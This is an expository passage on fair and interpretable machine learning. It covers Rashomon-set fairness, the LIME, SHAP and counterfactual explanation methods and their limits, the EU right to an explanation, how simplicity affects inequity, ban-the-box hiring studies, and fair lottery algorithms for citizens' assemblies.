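| Tree | Leaves | Error rate | Objective | Gap in flag rates between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 32.0% | 0.360 | 12 points |
| 2 | 4 | 32.4% | 0.364 | 5 points |
| 3 | 5 | 31.5% | 0.365 | 3 points |
| 4 | 8 | 30.0% | 0.380 | 2 points |

Ordinary training returns tree 1. With ε at 0.02, trees 2 and 3 also qualify, and a designer who cares about independence can choose tree 3, or tree 2 if the tree can have at most four leaves. Once the set of trees is known, the designer can find the fairest by checking each one once. The designer can also reject a tree for reasons that aren't in the objective, such as a split that makes no sense to a probation officer.

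A designer can also search for the fairest model directly, an approach that *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls "enumeration-free". Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, make the group gap the objective and turn size and accuracy into constraints:

minimise the gap between groups, subject to size ≤ α and error ≤ lowest possible error + ε

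The gap is positive when it favours one group and negative when it favours the other, so minimising and then maximising it gives its full range. Models within one percentage point of the best training accuracy ranged from highly favourable to significantly unfavourable for a protected group. Tighter limits on model size narrowed the choice of models and sometimes did more harm to particular subgroups. Other researchers have since studied this conflict between size limits and fairness as a theorem.

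One scoring system, trained to predict credit card defaults, adds two points for being female. Anyone reading the scoring table can see this. The system predicted default more often for women than for men, by 4.6 percentage points. Removing those two points might not close the gap, because other features can carry some of the same information.

The method could also matter in court. An American employer whose hiring practice disadvantages a protected group may defend it as a business necessity, which involves showing that no less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose. A solver can prove that no scoring system of a given size and accuracy has a smaller gap on the employer's data, but it can't rule out a better model of another kind or one trained on better records.

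Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* that designers have to search for fair models deliberately, because an arbitrary choice from the set is not good enough. But when a designer picks the tree with the smallest gap on the training data from among a trillion, part of its apparent fairness may be due to chance. The designer therefore needs to measure the gap again on records that were not used to choose the tree.

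## Explaining the decisions of complex models

A lender may keep a random forest or a neural network because no interpretable model predicts repayment as well, or because it bought the system and cannot replace it. Nobody can follow the whole calculation, but the lender can still run the model on any record, including invented ones. Post-hoc explanation methods rely on this ability to run the model. They keep the trained model f fixed and look for something simple to report about its output for one person, x. Each method has its own objective, which determines what questions the explanation can answer.

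### Fitting a simple model nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates the complex model in the neighbourhood of a single record. It looks for a simple model g, usually a short linear formula, that minimises:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum covers altered copies z of the record. The weight π(z) shrinks as z gets further from the original, so g has to match f closely only for similar records. Ω(g) penalises complexity, in practice by limiting the number of features in g. The algorithm has four steps:

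1. Make many copies of the record, removing randomly chosen features from each, such as words from a text.
2. Run the complex model on every copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
4. Choose a few features and fit a linear formula to the model's outputs. The coefficients are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied their explanation method, LIME, to a classifier that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist discussions with 94% accuracy on test data. In one explanation, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that its accuracy score did not reveal.

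LIME works less well when the model is highly nonlinear near the record, because no linear formula can then approximate it closely. The software can measure and report how well the formula fits. Because LIME fits the formula to randomly altered copies of the record, another run can produce different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this uncertainty.

### Dividing the output among the features

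SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applies a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The features are the members and the model's output is the winnings. With n features, feature i gets this share, called its Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. If a person's features are revealed one at a time in random order, the fraction is the chance that exactly the features in S come before i, so φᵢ is the average change in expected output when i is revealed.

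Lundberg and Lee consider all explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up. They prove that only Shapley values meet three conditions:

- *Local accuracy*: the attributions, added to the output when no features are known, equal the model's actual output.
- *Missingness*: a feature that is absent from the record gets zero.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall.

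The proof takes v as given, but someone has to decide how to fill in the unknown features. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output among people who share the known features. Their practical methods often treat features as independent and replace the missing values with values from other people's records, which can give different numbers when features are correlated. The calculation is also slow. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so the software usually estimates the Shapley values from a sample. One version, Kernel SHAP, runs LIME's regression with weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

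A small example shows what the numbers leave out. A loan applicant has a steady job and savings, and the model approves her (an output of 1). The baseline is an applicant with neither, whom it refuses (0). The model might require both features, or it might accept either. The table shows how much each feature adds when it is revealed:

| Order | Loan needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Job, then savings | Job 0, savings 1 | Job 1, savings 0 |
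| Savings, then job | Job 1, savings 0 | Job 0, savings 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |

Two models can give identical explanations for approving an applicant, citing her job and one other feature, even though one model requires both features and the other requires only one of them. If she lost her job, the first model would refuse her and the second would still approve her.

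LIME's coefficients depend on its settings. If it gives all four combinations of job and savings equal weight, both coefficients are again 0.5 for either model. If each removed feature divides a copy's weight by ten, both coefficients are about 0.91 when the loan needs both features and 0.09 when either is enough. The narrower weighting distinguishes the models because it emphasizes the effect of removing one feature. An applicant who receives only the coefficients cannot tell which weighting the lender used.

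### The smallest change that alters the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have led to a different decision. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells him that it would have approved him at £45,000. To find such an explanation, the software searches for a new record x′ that gets the desired output y′ and is as close as possible to the real one:

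min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The procedure resembles training, except that the model's parameters stay fixed and the record changes. In practice, the software solves for x′ repeatedly, increasing λ until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance as a starting point:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how far people typically are from the median. Suppose it is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for debt. If either £15,000 more income or £4,000 less debt would reverse a refusal, dividing each change by its MAD gives distances of 1.5 and 2, so the lender would report the change in income, the smaller of the two. Adding up absolute differences also favours changing only a few features, which makes the explanation shorter.

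The counterfactuals depend heavily on the choice of distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a network with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance test scores and race. When they used squared differences without adjusting for scale, one counterfactual required an earlier grade average of 8.4 from a student whose real average was 2.7. With the distance above, the counterfactuals mostly changed test scores, but for both Black students among the five examples, they also changed race. The network would have predicted an average grade for one of these two students, who had scored 28 on the test, if the student had scored 33.5 and been white.

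A counterfactual that mentions race shows that the model depends on it, but a model may also penalise an applicant's race without the counterfactual mentioning it, because some other change can be enough to reverse the decision.

Counterfactuals distinguish the two models in the example with a job and savings. If approval requires both features, losing either one reverses the decision, but if either is enough, the decision changes only when the applicant loses both.

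Applicants may still read too much into a counterfactual. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account whose bank tells her that she needs $14,000. She saves $5,000 a year and reapplies at 34 with $14,000. The bank's explanation was true, but only for a 32-year-old with exactly $14,000. A complicated model might reject her because she is now 34, and it might even reject her if she had $15,000 instead.

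### What attributions cannot reveal

SHAP's failure to distinguish the two lending models is an example of a general problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the person's record.

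Suppose a user wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. The theorem has three conditions:

- Income can vary within some range around the applicant's own.
- The baseline includes incomes outside that range.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour the user is asking about with a simple bent line elsewhere.

Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition. Linear models do not, and for them SHAP correctly shows the effect of each feature.

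Under these conditions, any test that uses only the attributions satisfies:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity here is the test's chance of correctly answering "raise", and sensitivity is its chance of correctly answering "lower", each measured on the model for which the test does worst. Someone who ignores the model and answers "lower" 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Under the theorem, no use of the attributions can guarantee a better combination than such guessing.

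An example with income as the only feature shows why. An applicant earning £50,000 scores 0.6, and the baseline applicant, earning £20,000, scores 0.4. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be the difference, 0.2. That attribution is the same whether the score is still rising at £50,000 or peaked at £45,000 and is now falling. With more features, the proof keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes it elsewhere to give the attribution any chosen value.

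This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on the models that companies train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They moved features by up to 10% of their range in either direction and measured how the output changed. They then checked how well the attributions predicted which direction would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and two other methods that rely only on the model's behavior near the record sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was roughly as bad as guessing.

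SHAP and counterfactual explanations also have limits. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could treat other people, beyond what the prediction itself reveals. The paper proves that SHAP explanations are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, and that counterfactuals are uninformative if it could be any smooth function. Both become informative when the model is simple enough, for example when a tree has limited depth or a score cannot change too steeply. This supports Rudin's preference for interpretable models, although a model simple enough for informative explanations can still be too large for a person to follow.

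Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question first and then querying the model directly. To find out whether the applicant with a job and savings needs both, the lender can run the model twice, removing a different feature each time. Harder questions take more runs. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether ten pixels of a watermark affect a model that reads X-rays. If the output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, with no false alarms, more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. This approach also requires access to the model, which an applicant rarely has.

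### Conflicting and misleading explanations

Engineers often compare several explanation methods, and the results frequently conflict. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. It then compared six methods. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly reversed order. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much better on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

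In a further study, Krishna and colleagues asked people who work with explanations how they resolve such conflicts. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) replies that many of these methods calculate different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. In the loan example, LIME's 0.91 and SHAP's 0.5 are both correct for the quantities they measure. That is a good defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help an applicant who receives a ranked list of reasons without knowing which quantity was used to rank them.

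The explanation for a decision can also depend on the type of model used. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found across 24 datasets that models with identical predictions could have substantially different attributions, especially when one was tree-based and the other linear. A lender's choice between equally accurate models may therefore affect the reasons it gives for its decisions.

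A dishonest lender could exploit this freedom. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes experiments by Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020) on income and reoffending data, in which both LIME and SHAP gave innocuous explanations of biased models, with very little loss of accuracy. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a company does not need to target a particular method. Since no single explanation is the true one, a company whose interests conflict with the applicant's can choose one that she cannot contest.

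*Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) notes that regulations justify adverse action notices, which give consumers the reasons for an unfavourable credit decision, partly as a way to prevent discrimination. But an auditor who wants to know whether a lender treats groups differently would learn more by comparing its decisions across groups than by reading its explanations.

### What a right to an explanation requires

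The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, but it mentions an explanation only in a non-binding recital. Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the GDPR created no binding right to an explanation, and proposed counterfactuals as explanations companies could provide anyway.

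The EU's highest court took a different view in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator had refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good. An earlier ruling, discussed in Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), had established that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.

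In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in the customer's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and contest the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, and the system's complexity does not excuse the company from this duty. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

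Publishing a neural network's parameters alone would not satisfy the ruling, though the ruling does not specify a technical method. A short scorecard could easily meet the standard because a customer can see every feature and its points. A large scorecard would still need a plain summary.

A list of SHAP values would identify the data that mattered, relative to some baseline. But it would not tell the customer whether a higher income would have helped her, so she might not know what to contest. LIME shares this problem, and its linear formula only approximates the procedure the company "actually applied". *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) scored methods against a different law, the EU's AI Act, and placed SHAP among the best for faithfulness to the model. Given Bilodeau and colleagues' results, that ranking should not reassure someone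 who wants to know how to get a different decision. Decision trees and anchors, which are short rules that hold for most similar records, scored best for simplicity.

Counterfactuals come closest to the Court's suggestion that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A regulator can also check a counterfactual by running the model on the altered record. But a single counterfactual may omit most of the data the company used, including the data that would give the customer grounds for complaint. Several counterfactuals, together with a list of the data used, would be a more convincing answer.

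Günther and colleagues suggest adding an "explanation card" that states when the advice holds. In their example from German credit data, a lender tells an applicant to open a savings account and put in 100 marks. The card adds that saving more would also work, that the advice fails if he opens a current account, and that a new job or more dependants might change the decision. They propose these cards as a way to meet parts of the AI Act, which provides for a right to clear and meaningful explanations of certain decisions. The lender has to work out these limits from the model, which is easy for a small decision tree and much harder for a large neural network.

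None of these formats would have helped the Austrian customer if the company's account of its procedure was false. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the actual assessment and the one she received. To check for a difference, a court or regulator would need the records and the model, or at least the ability to run it.

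## How simplicity and secrecy affect fairness

Making a model easier to read can make it less fair, though people often expect the opposite because a rule that anyone can read leaves less room for hidden bias. Designers usually make a model readable by leaving information out, and an applicant from a disadvantaged group may have needed that information to show her ability. Laws that hide facts such as a criminal record from a decision maker can cause a similar problem.

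### A model of simplification

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, consider a decision maker, such as a college, that ranks applicants and admits them from the top. Each applicant has features x and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. A function f(x) gives her true merit. It ignores group, so two applicants with the same features have the same merit whichever group they belong to. D's disadvantage is that its members become rarer, relative to A's, at every step up in merit. If μ(x, A) is the share of all applicants who have features x and belong to A, then whenever f(x) > f(x′):

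μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D)

The college simplifies the ranking by sorting applicants into cells. Each cell fixes the values of some features and ignores the rest, and everyone in it gets the cell's average merit as a score. The leaves of a short decision tree are such cells. A rule counts as simple only if at least one cell contains applicants of different merit.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a rule by the average merit of the people it admits and the share of them who belong to D. They prove that every simple rule has an alternative that does at least as well on both measures however many people the college admits, and better on both for some number of places. They also prove that adding group membership to a simple rule that ignores it never lowers average merit or raises D's share, and that for at least some number of places it raises average merit and lowers D's share.

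Suppose 100 members of each group apply for 45 places. They are alike in every respect except that 60 members of A and 30 members of D wrote strong essays. An applicant with a strong essay has merit 1, and everyone else has merit 0. The table shows the average results of five rules:

| Rule | Average merit | D's share |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays and group | 0.45 | 50% |
| Put D's strong essays in a separate top cell | 0.78 | 80% |
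| Ignore essays, use group | 0.60 | 0% |
| Read all essays, ignore group | 1.00 | 33% |
| Read all essays, prefer D in a tie | 1.00 | 67% |

A college that ignores essays has a single cell and must choose at random. If it moves D's 30 strong essay writers into a separate cell, it admits all of them and draws the other 15 at random from the remaining 170 applicants. Those 15 include about five strong essay writers and six members of D, so both measures improve.

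If the college learns only which group each applicant belongs to, it fills every place from A, because average merit is 0.60 in A and 0.30 in D. If it read the essays, group membership would add no information about merit, so the college has a reason to discriminate only because it ignores them.

The general proofs use the same techniques. In a simple rule, a cell that contains both groups contains the same combinations of features from each, so its best applicants include members of D. Moving a few of them into a higher cell raises both average merit and D's share. The proof is harder when every cell that mixes people of different merit contains only one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that some member of A must then score higher than a member of D with identical features, and that partly correcting this mistake improves both measures. The result about group membership follows from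 D's disadvantage. In any cell that ignores group and mixes people of different merit, members of A have higher average merit, so splitting the cell by group ranks them above members of D.

A limit on the number of features a college can use can make group membership more useful than a feature that affects merit. Suppose three features matter, and an applicant has merit 1 if she has at least two of them and 0 otherwise. Members of A have each feature with probability 0.9 and members of D with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and the groups are the same size. If the college admits the half of applicants who have a given feature, their average merit is 0.91. If it admits the members of A instead, the average is 0.97.

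### What the theorems leave open

The rule that improves both measures in the essay example treats D's strong essays differently from A's. If the law forbids this, the college must choose between higher merit and a larger share for D, because reading every essay without regard to group raises average merit to 1 but cuts D's share from 50% to 33%. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that ranking everyone by true merit can admit fewer members of D than a simple rule does. They allow rules to use group membership partly because the groups might reflect something colleges already consider, such as growing up in a poor area, and partly because lawmakers should know what would be lost if they banned its use.

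This also limits what the theorems imply about black boxes. A complex model trained only for accuracy will come closest to the fourth row of the table, which gives D a lower share than the simplest rule does. The theorems guarantee that some fairer and more accurate rule exists, but a vendor has no particular reason to look for it.

The assumption about disadvantage is also strong. In one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, A's average merit is slightly higher than D's overall (0.18 compared with 0.17). But D's average is higher among people with the most important feature (0.825 compared with 0.72) and slightly higher among people without it. If a college that saw only this feature also learned applicants' groups, it would admit more members of D.

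Other kinds of simplicity may have different effects. A formula that adds up weighted features can give every applicant a different score, and that score need not equal the average merit of the people who receive it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to such formulas. They also assume that true merit is known. If paid coaching improves essays without making anyone a better student, a college that ignores essays may become both fairer and more accurate.

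### Hiding criminal records from employers

"Ban the box" laws are a practical test of what happens when a decision maker loses access to a feature. They forbid employers to ask about criminal convictions on job applications but let them check later in hiring. Supporters hoped the laws would especially help Black men, who are more likely to have a record.

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after such laws took effect. They gave the applicants distinctively Black or white names and varied at random whether they had a felony conviction. Autor (2025), in *Crime, policy, and prejudice*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces the callback rates from before the laws:

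| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Employer asks, applicant has a record | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Employer asks, applicant has no record | 13.1% | 14.0% |
| Employer does not ask | 9.4% | 12.5% |

Employers that asked about criminal records gave the answer great weight but treated Black and white applicants much alike. White applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before ban-the-box laws made these employers stop asking, and 43% more afterwards. This estimate allows for concurrent changes at employers whose applications the laws did not affect. In a 2016 draft, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, Agan and Starr report that Black applicants without records lost callbacks and white applicants with records gained them.

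Employers therefore seem to have used race to guess whether an applicant had a conviction once they could no longer see that information, much as the college did when it stopped reading essays. American law forbids this even when the generalisation is accurate, but the law is hard to enforce. The theory doesn't fit this case exactly, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that the college knows each group's true average, whereas Agan and Starr think employers exaggerated the racial difference in convictions.

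A rough calculation supports Agan and Starr's view. Their draft cites an estimate that 25% of Black Americans and 6% of other Americans have a felony conviction, and a record reduced an applicant's chance of a callback by 5.2 percentage points. If employers had assumed those rates and reduced callbacks in proportion, the racial gap would have grown by (0.25 − 0.06) × 5.2, or about one point. It grew by about four points, but that estimate is imprecise, and a true increase of one point would also be consistent with the data.

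Hiding records backfires only under some conditions, which Autor sets out in a simple model. In an example with invented numbers, an employer gains 10 from hiring someone without a record, 2 from hiring someone with one, and 6 from hiring someone from another group, in which nobody has a record. Asking about records costs 1 per applicant, and a background check costs 2.

- If 40% of the first group have records, the employer initially asks and hires only people without one. After a ban, checking is no longer worth the cost, and a random member of the group is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. This is more than 6, so the employer hires from the group without checking, and people with records benefit.
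- If 60% have records, a random member is worth only 5.2. Finding someone without a record takes 2.5 checks on average, which reduces the gain from hiring them to 10 − 5 = 5. The employer therefore stops hiring from the group, and the people who lose are those without records.

Studies of actual employment have produced mixed results. *The Unintended Consequences of “Ban the Box”* (Doleac and Hansen, 2020) found that the laws reduced the probability of employment for young, low-skilled Black men by 3.4 percentage points. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2025) corrected errors in the coding of the laws and found a similar effect in one national survey, but no significant effect in another, much larger one. *Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) extended the analysis to 2019, by which time more of the laws covered private employers, and found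 no systematic effect on the employment of less educated men of any race. Kaestner and Wang suggest that the laws are hard to enforce and that many employers were already willing to hire people with criminal records.

These results don't contradict the experiment, which measured callbacks for entry-level jobs, mostly at chain businesses. An applicant who gets no call from one shop may find work at another. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that hiding records increased discrimination at the first stage of hiring, but weak evidence that it reduced Black men's employment overall.

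### What simplicity does for auditors

The theorems compare the results of rules but do not account for how people find and correct mistakes, which is easier when a rule is simple. For example, an applicant who knows that a college ignores essays can object that hers was excellent. *MIMIC-IF* (2021), an evaluation of models trained on hospital records, cites work in which interpretations helped to detect and reduce bias that arose when people collected or labelled data.

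An auditor can find a disparity by comparing any model's decisions across groups, but a readable model helps her find the cause. In the essay example, she would see equal admission rates for both groups and might approve the college's rule. She would notice that the rule gave D's best applicants no way to stand out only if she knew what it left out.

Making a model fairer can make it harder to interpret. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on fairness, interpretability and privacy, notes that fairness methods which change the training data often transform features until they lose their original meaning. For example, a judge can understand "four previous arrests", but not the output of an encoder trained to conceal race. The survey also reports that, in practice, the trade-off between fairness and interpretability depends on the data. The Rashomon set, which is the set of models with nearly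 equal accuracy, may contain a model that is both simple and fairer than the one in use.

### Explanations that fit some groups better

An organisation that keeps a complex model and explains it afterwards may give some groups worse explanations than others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested four explanation methods on data about incomes, American bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They measured fidelity, which is how well the simple model behind an explanation reproduces the complex model's predictions.

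The largest gaps appeared in LIME's explanations of neural networks. On the income data, fidelity differed by 20.6 percentage points between men and women. On the bar exam data, fidelity for the racial group with the worst explanations was 21.4 points below the overall average. The corresponding gaps on the other two datasets were below 3 points. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority.

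SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because its attributions always add up to the model's output. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues restricted it to fewer features, as people often do to make an explanation easier to read. LIME's gaps also grew with fewer features, so simpler explanations were less fair here too.

*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) also measured other properties, including whether explanations were stable, and found that SHAP was among the methods more likely to show disparities between groups. Disparities were also more likely when the model being explained was complex and nonlinear.

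Unequal fidelity can mislead an auditor who relies on the explanations. Suppose a model flags 40% of one group and 20% of another, while the simple model that explains it flags 30% and 20%. The auditor would see a 10-point gap when the real gap is 20 points. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the error in the apparent gap equals the difference between the groups' average errors. If the simple model errs equally often in both directions within each group, the apparent gap is correct, but many individuals still get explanations that don't match their decisions.

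Retraining the explanation methods to do better on difficult cases reduced some fidelity gaps but did not eliminate them. Gaps also shrank on the intensive care data when Balagopalan and colleagues used only features that revealed little about a patient's sex. An interpretable model avoids the problem because the model is the explanation.

### Hiding protected traits and measuring disparities

Balagopalan and colleagues could find these gaps only because their data recorded people's race or sex. An organisation that practises fairness through unawareness may not have this data, but its model can still respond to group membership. In all four of the study's datasets, an algorithm could predict the protected trait better than chance from the remaining features.

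Missing data have also made the effects of ban-the-box laws harder to study. Agan and Starr point out in their draft that the national surveys do not ask about criminal records, so researchers cannot use the surveys to see whether people with records gained while people without records lost. Their experiment could separate these effects because they assigned each applicant's record and name.

One way to ease the tension is to control who sees a trait and when. A lender could keep race in a separate file that its auditors can access but its loan officers and model cannot. It could also use race during training, as Agarwal and colleagues' method does, and then make decisions without it. Neither arrangement would permit the rule that helped D in the essay example, because the college must know each applicant's group when it makes its decision. People may also have good reasons not to tell a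 lender their race, particularly if they doubt it will stay in the separate file.

An auditor who has no record of traits such as race can try to guess them from information such as names and addresses, but wrong guesses usually hide part of a disparity. Suppose a court flags 50% of defendants in one racial group and 20% in another of the same size, and the auditor guesses correctly for 80% of each. If her mistakes are unrelated to the flags, 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44% of the people she assigns to the first group are flagged, compared with 26% of those she assigns to the second. She would report a gap of 18 points when the real one is 30. She could correct the figure if she knew her error rate, but measuring it would require the recorded race of at least some defendants.

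## Choosing citizens' assemblies by a fair and checkable lottery

Citizens' assemblies are randomly chosen panels that deliberate on policy. Two in Ireland led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. Organisers want the selection to be fair and the public to be able to check it. Computer scientists have built selection algorithms with explicit objectives for both fairness and transparency.

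### Invitations, volunteers and quotas

Organisers begin by inviting thousands of people at random. In Germany, municipalities hold the address lists, so organisers can invite people from only a limited number of cities. *City Sampling for Citizens’ Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues) develops ways to keep everyone's chance equal despite this. Typically only 2 to 5% of those invited agree to take part (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020, *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*), and some groups, such as graduates, volunteer more readily than others. An algorithm then picks the panel at random from the volunteers, subject to quotas. For example, a panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.

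With n volunteers and k places, an equal lottery would give everyone a chance of k/n, but the quotas usually rule this out. Suppose ten people volunteer, eight with a degree and two without, and a panel of four must have two of each. An equal lottery would give each person a 40% chance. Under the quotas, each graduate has a chance of 2/8, or 25%, and both non-graduates are certain of a place.

A graduate who claims to have no degree becomes one of three people competing for two places, which raises her chance of selection from 25% to 67%. The two people who really have no degree each see their chance fall from 100% to 67%, so together they fill an average of 1.33 places instead of two.

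*Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case with numbers based on a real selection. A panel on climate policy reserves two of its ten places for people who are less concerned about climate change, but only four of the 100 volunteers fit that description. Any one of the other 96 could raise their chance of selection from 8% to 40% by lying about their opinion, and organisers could not check. When some groups volunteer more readily than others, no algorithm can both make the panel representative and remove the incentive to lie.

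### Raising the lowest chance

Older selection algorithms added people to the panel one at a time, avoiding choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. They usually found a valid panel but did not control each volunteer's chance of being selected. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) ran one such algorithm 10,000 times on data from each of ten real assemblies. In the largest pool, 1,727 volunteers competed for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4%, but the least favoured volunteer had a chance of at most 0.03%. Volunteers with many overrepresented features had the lowest chances.

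Their alternative, Leximin, makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In the largest pool, Leximin raised the lowest chance to 2.6%. Across the ten assemblies, its lowest chance was between 26% and 65% of an equal share.

The number of valid panels is far too large to list, but a fair lottery needs only a few of them, because the objective depends only on individuals' chances. The algorithm finds them by a technique called column generation:

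1. Start with a small set of panels that meet the quotas.
2. Find the fairest lottery over the panels in the set.
3. Search for the valid panel that promises the largest improvement, add it to the set and repeat step 2.
4. Stop when the most promising panel is already in the set. No lottery over any panels can then be fairer by the chosen measure.

Organisers can run Leximin on a free website called Panelot. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation, had used the algorithm to select more than 40 panels. In Australia, newDemocracy's *Stratified Random Selection Tool* offers a similar method and a simpler one, with a warning that the simpler one is "not always fair to individuals".

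### Three ways to measure equality

Leximin takes no account of how high the highest chance gets. Minimax does the reverse and makes the highest chance as low as possible. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, proposed a compromise called Goldilocks, which minimises:

highest chance / average chance + γ × average chance / lowest chance

The number γ sets how much weight the lowest chance gets. When γ is 0, the objective is the same as Minimax. Baharav and Flanigan mostly use 1.

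In the ten-person example the quotas fix everyone's chance, so the objectives cannot differ. They do differ in a pool of 20 people with two sets of quotas. Nine are graduates from the city, one is from the countryside and has no degree, five are from the city without a degree, and five are rural graduates. A panel of four must have two people from the city and two graduates. Any panel with a city graduate must then also include the rural volunteer without a degree, because otherwise the quotas don't balance. The average chance is 20%, and the three objectives give these results:

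| | Rural, no degree (1 person) | City graduates (9 people) | Everyone else (10 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 11.1% | 20% |
| Minimax | 33.3% | 3.7% | 33.3% |
| Goldilocks (γ = 1) | 60% | 6.7% | 28% |

Leximin puts the rural volunteer on every panel because that is the only way to give the city graduates as much as an 11.1% chance of selection. Suppose he lied and is really a tenth city graduate. If he had told the truth, no valid panel could have included him, so lying raises his chance from zero to 100%. Flanigan and colleagues prove that a liar can gain this much under Leximin however large the pool is. Minimax limits the gain but can leave other volunteers with no chance of selection.

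Baharav and Flanigan worked out how much each objective can guarantee if c of the n volunteers coordinate their lies. The table gives the results when every combination of features in the pool belongs to many people. It treats the panel size as fixed and leaves out constant factors:

| | Largest gain from lying, in the worst case | Lowest chance, in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | at least c/n | 1/n |
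| Minimax | 1/n | 0 |
| Goldilocks (γ = 1) | at most √c/n | at least 1/(n√c) |

(The 1/n for Minimax comes from Flanigan and colleagues' analysis, in which panels need to meet the quotas only on average.)

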